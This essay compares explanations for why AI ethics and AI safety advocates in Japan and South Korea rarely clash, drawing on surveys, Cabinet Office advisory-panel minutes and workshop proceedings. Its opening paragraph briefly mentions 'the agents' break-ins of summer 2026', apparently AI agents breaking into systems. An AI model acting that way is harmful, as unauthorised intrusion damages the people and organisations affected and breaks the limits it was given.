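People can be fairly relaxed about AI in general and still fear a particular harm. Ziegler (2026), *91 Prozent der Menschen in Japan fürchten Manipulation durch KI‑generierte Falschinformationen*, reports a Yomiuri Shimbun poll in which 91% of people in Japan feared manipulation through AI-generated false information. Pew instead asked people to weigh their concern about AI against their excitement. The Yomiuri poll also came out after the agents' break-ins of summer 2026, while Pew's came out more than a year before them.

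Even a perfect survey of how much people worry about AI could not show whether those with different concerns are rivals. If one person fears that software will reject her job application and another fears that a terrorist will use AI to make a weapon, both may tell Pew that they are more concerned than excited. Pew counts them together and does not ask what either thinks of the other's priorities. Most respondents also belong to no campaign, and a few people can carry on a public dispute. In 2023, the four researchers behind *Stochastic Parrots* needed only a short statement to do so.

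The idea that a calm public keeps advocates quiet doesn't fit South Korea. If it were right, Korean rights groups should be the quietest of all, but they have fought the government and AI companies for years. Public calm may still limit how many supporters they can recruit.

### Advisory committees

A second possibility is that Japanese officials bring potential opponents into the same meetings, which would give a researcher who expects to see the head of the AI safety institute every few weeks a reason to be polite.

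The published attendance lists support part of this explanation. The AI Strategy Council and the study group on AI law met jointly in February 2025, and a new expert panel under the AI Promotion Act first met that September.

| Members attending | February 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research centres | 8 | 6 |
| Companies and industry associations | 6 | 7 |
| Law firms | 3 | 2 |
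| J-AISI | 1 | 1 |
| Consumer groups | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 19 | 16 |

Arisa Ema, the ethics researcher, and Akiko Murakami, the head of J-AISI, attended both meetings. Twelve of the 16 people at the September meeting had also attended in February. The other four came from companies: Sakana AI, ABEJA, Sony and the advertising group Hakuhodo DY.

In the Cabinet Office's minutes of the September meeting, the two concerns fitted together easily. Ema wanted the first basic plan to mention each individual's dignity, and asked developers to take care that biased data did not make life worse for disadvantaged people. She also asked the government to add the word "trustworthy" to its slogan about being the easiest country to develop and use AI in, and wanted an open debate on military AI. Murakami wanted J-AISI to lead the country's AI safety strategy.

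Other members asked for both. Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer, wanted more money for J-AISI's staff and suggested a compensation fund for harm caused by AI. Yuko Harayama, a former university professor, wanted the government to protect teenagers before AI affected their development irreversibly. Naoto Ikugai, a law professor, wanted officials to check whether existing law could deal with deepfakes and AI at work. He also proposed a code of conduct for some developers of foundation models, the large general models that companies use to build other products.

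The minutes record nobody opposing anyone else's request. They are only a summary, though, and officials may have left out some friction.

The February meeting shows how a committee can accept a report despite sharper disagreement among its members. According to 内閣府's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), the meeting lasted half an hour. Officials said they had revised the interim report after the public consultation without changing its substance. One unnamed member argued that the state's duty to protect people's lives, property and rights could sometimes outweigh short-term innovation. Another wanted stronger protection against discrimination, privacy violations and fraud. The chair then asked whether everyone accepted the report, and nobody objected.

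The first of these remarks might have started a public argument about the government's priorities if someone had made it in a newspaper. It was made in the committee instead, and appears as one anonymous line in the minutes, which record a unanimous decision.

Officials choose the committee members, and they may choose people who already get along. If so, the committees are calm because of who was selected, and we can learn little from them about how serving on a committee affects its members. The absence of consumer groups in September makes this explanation more likely.

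South Korea's presidential AI council has more formal power than the Japanese panel, which elects its own chair and gives advice. The Korean council also seems to have been less open to rights advocates, since the human rights commission had to ask for human rights experts to be included. This evidence is indirect, and a list of the council's members would be better. But a less open council would fit Korean groups' complaints that they learned of important decisions too late, and advocates who were left out would have more reason to protest publicly.

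Committees therefore help to explain why Korean rights groups are louder, but not why excluded critics in either country leave safety advocates alone.

The panels may have contributed to Japan's change of direction. Ikugai and Jun Okada wrote the 2024 frontier-model proposal, then sat on the panels before joining the working group of autumn 2026. Ikugai had asked for rules for developers of some foundation models 14 months before that group outlined binding rules. A standing panel kept people with this idea close to the government until events made ministers more receptive.

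### Few laboratories and few safety campaigners

English-speaking critics of the extinction statement faced opponents with money and influence, so they stood to lose something by staying silent. Advocates in Japan and South Korea may have had much less to compete for.

At the September meeting, Masaya Mori of Hakuhodo DY told the Japanese panel that private investment in AI was about ten times as high in China as in Japan, and about a hundred times as high in the United States. If safety work received the same small share of AI investment everywhere, American safety researchers would have about a hundred times as much to spend as Japanese ones. The American share is probably larger, since many American safety researchers work for the companies that build the most capable models.

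Public money for safety was also scarce. J-AISI's early budget was small, and most of its work covered everyday harms, so ethics researchers seeking funding there would not have needed to take it from a rival camp.

Ethics and safety advocates also had little attention to compete for. The September minutes cover bias, false information, copyright, children, jobs and military AI, but not extinction or people losing control of AI, so nobody on that panel had grounds to accuse a colleague of distracting the government with talk of superintelligence.

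The evidence about money is weaker for South Korea. By December 2025, no AI system there had reached the computing threshold at which the AI Basic Act's safety duty applies, but the government was paying for a national language model. A safety movement, had one existed, could have made demands on that programme.

Scarce money alone doesn't explain the lack of conflict well, since it could also make advocates compete harder. The small number of safety campaigners explains it better, because ethics advocates have hardly any local opponents.

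This explanation has a weakness, because people in Tokyo and Seoul can read what Sam Altman or Geoffrey Hinton says about extinction. Japanese creators already oppose American AI companies over copyright, so they could also attack those companies' warnings. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke complained in an English-language newspaper in Japan that such warnings are a distraction. But a foreign warning doesn't directly affect a Japanese budget or a Korean bill, which may be why few people in either country have bothered to answer it.

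The number of AI laboratories affects whether ethics and safety advocates clash less than the number of campaigners does. Ren Ito, a co-founder of Sakana AI, told the panel that a company no longer needs hundreds of billions or trillions of yen to enter the field. More laboratories could therefore open in Japan without anyone starting a campaign there about AI catastrophe.

The small number of safety campaigners does not predict Japan's planned duties for providers of the most capable models, which officials and lawyers drafted without a large domestic movement behind them. Nor does it explain why Korean rights groups are stronger than Japanese ones, since those groups belong to the ethics camp. But this explanation can be tested soon, because J-AISI's budget is growing and the Diet may debate the new duties in 2027. If safety campaigners become influential in Japan and ethics advocates still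 don't clash with them, their small numbers were not the reason for the lack of conflict.

### Population decline and labour shortage

A country short of workers has a reason to welcome AI. For example, a care home that can't find night staff doesn't dismiss anyone when it buys a monitoring system. Unfair treatment and job loss are major subjects of AI ethics, so in theory a labour shortage would leave ethics advocates with fewer grievances.

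On the Japanese panel, Murakami described AI as a necessity for a country with a severe labour shortage, and Yoshihiro Kawahara, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, called its use a survival strategy for a country with a low birth rate. Digital Watch reports that officials and companies hope AI will ease a labour shortfall projected for 2040.

Some survey results are consistent with this. According to Stanford HAI, more than 60% of people in both Japan and South Korea expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates. In the United States, 67% expected AI to eliminate jobs.

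Other results seem to contradict this, at least for South Korea. In S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026), two-thirds of South Korean internet users felt that AI might replace their jobs, compared with about half in the United States and China. Both findings can be true, since a 50-year-old bank clerk, for example, may believe that AI will create many jobs but not expect to get one. The general mood may also have worsened, since Lippert's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) found pessimism about jobs and inequality in a survey of 37 countries.

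Labour shortages occur in particular occupations, which national figures don't show. Japan may need more nurses, but that doesn't help an illustrator whose clients have started using an image generator. Mori asked the government to study AI's effects on employment carefully and keep paying for retraining, and pointed out that digital tools had increased stress among employees. Hiroaki Kitano of Sony warned that some Silicon Valley companies want AI and robots to make human labour optional. If they succeed, a policy designed for a labour shortage would have to deal with a lack of jobs.

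A labour shortage can even cause an ethical dispute, as the South Korean government's plan for care robots did.

Need has not led workplaces to embrace AI either. Only a small share of Japanese employees use AI tools, which Digital Watch attributes to a lack of skills and cautious company cultures. In a University of Melbourne survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, which Stanford HAI summarises, workers in Japan, South Korea and Portugal reported the least employer support for learning about AI.

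The explanation again fits South Korea poorly. South Korea's birth rate is even lower than Japan's, so its unions and rights groups should be quieter, but they are louder. A labour shortage could at most reduce one kind of complaint about AI. It gives ethics advocates no reason to avoid criticising people who warn of extinction, and it has little to do with rules about biological weapons.

### Culture

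The best-known cultural explanation starts with Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, in which spirits may inhabit natural things and objects. People who grow up with this idea, the argument goes, find it easier to accept a machine as a companion. Popular fiction supposedly reinforces this acceptance, since Japanese children meet friendly robots such as Astro Boy, while Western audiences learn from *The Terminator* to expect machines to revolt. If so, warnings that AI will turn on humanity would seem less believable in Japan, and ethics advocates would have little reason to rebut them.

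Some people close to policy believe a version of this. Fukuoka told the September panel that AI could be more than a tool and create value with people, and called this view one of Japan's cultural strengths. The idea also has academic defenders and critics, several of whom met at a workshop in September 2023, where Kojiro Honda spoke on Japanese robot culture and ancient Shinto. The proceedings are in the German Institute for Japanese Studies' *Report on the Workshop Discursive and Material Dimensions of the Digital Transformation*.

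Jiré Emine Gözen, who introduced the first session, accepted that stories influence what engineers build and what politicians support, but she argued against dividing the world into an East that likes robots and a West that fears them. She cited Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which first appeared in his American fiction in 1942 and treat humans and machines as clearly separate. She thought Asimov's reception in Japan showed that ideas from both traditions had mixed.

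She also discussed the uncanny valley, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori's hypothesis that people like robots more as they become more human-like, until a robot that looks almost human suddenly disturbs them. She used it to illustrate how closely people and robots might coexist. The concept also suggests that Japanese people can find robots unsettling, since a Japanese engineer wrote the best-known description of that feeling.

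Anthropologists also question who promotes the cultural explanation and why. James Wright spoke at the workshop about the growing gap between science-fiction visions and the material reality of digital technology. The committee members he interviewed for an earlier study disagreed about whether the idea of an "AI network society" had anything to do with Japanese culture. Officials have a reason to present a technology as traditional when they want the public to accept it, so their accounts of Japanese culture are weak evidence of what the public believes.

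People's interactions with robots are also less romantic than the theory. Gentiane Venture, a roboticist at the University of Tokyo, told the workshop that people often get bored with robots and that keeping their interest is the real challenge.

Survey data also count against the idea. If Shinto or comics made people want machine companions, interest in them should be unusually high in Japan. In the Ipsos and Google survey, just over 40% of people in Japan felt any excitement about using AI for companionship, about the same as in Britain and well below the 52% worldwide and 67% in South Korea. Japan also had the highest share of people who said they didn't know, at 18%.

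South Korea has no Shinto tradition of its own and has a large Christian minority, so if this explanation were right, Koreans would fear AI more than Japanese people do. Instead, Korean respondents were more enthusiastic than Japanese respondents in every survey described here. Supporters could point to some other feature of Korean culture, but they would then need a different explanation for each country and would have no shared cause for the weak rivalry.

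A broader cultural explanation, that people in both countries dislike open confrontation, is easier to reject. Korean rights groups name their opponents in public, and comments submitted to the Japanese government described death threats in the dispute over AI art.

Culture also changes slowly, so Japan's religion and comics do not easily explain why the Diet passed a law without penalties in 2025 and the government outlined a bill with penalties in 2026.

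### How the explanations compare

The table gives a judgement on each explanation, with the developmental-state account included for comparison.

| Explanation | Weak rivalry in both countries | Stronger rights campaigning in South Korea | Japan's 2026 turn to binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental state | Poor: a growth-first government has no obvious way to stop critics from attacking each other | Partial: industrial policy provokes opposition, but Japan has such a policy too | Good: the rules protect the economy and fall mainly on foreign companies |
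| Public opinion | Poor: worry about AI does not reveal how advocates treat each other | Poor: Koreans are the less worried of the two publics | Poor: the surveys do not separate severe risks from others |
| Advisory committees | Partial: members in Japan have reason to be polite, but outsiders don't attack each other either | Good: Korean groups have less access, though the evidence is indirect | Partial: the panels kept supporters of such rules close to the government |
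| Few laboratories and safety campaigners | Good: ethics advocates have hardly any local opponents, though evidence from South Korea is thin | Poor: it concerns the safety side only | Poor: the rules came without a large domestic campaign |
| Labour shortage | Poor: it might reduce complaints about jobs, but not criticism between advocates | Poor: South Korea has the lower birth rate | Poor: it has little to do with weapons or cyberattacks |
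| Culture | Poor: Shinto cannot explain South Korea | Poor: the theory is about attitudes to robots, not about campaigning | Poor: the culture did not change between 2025 and 2026 |
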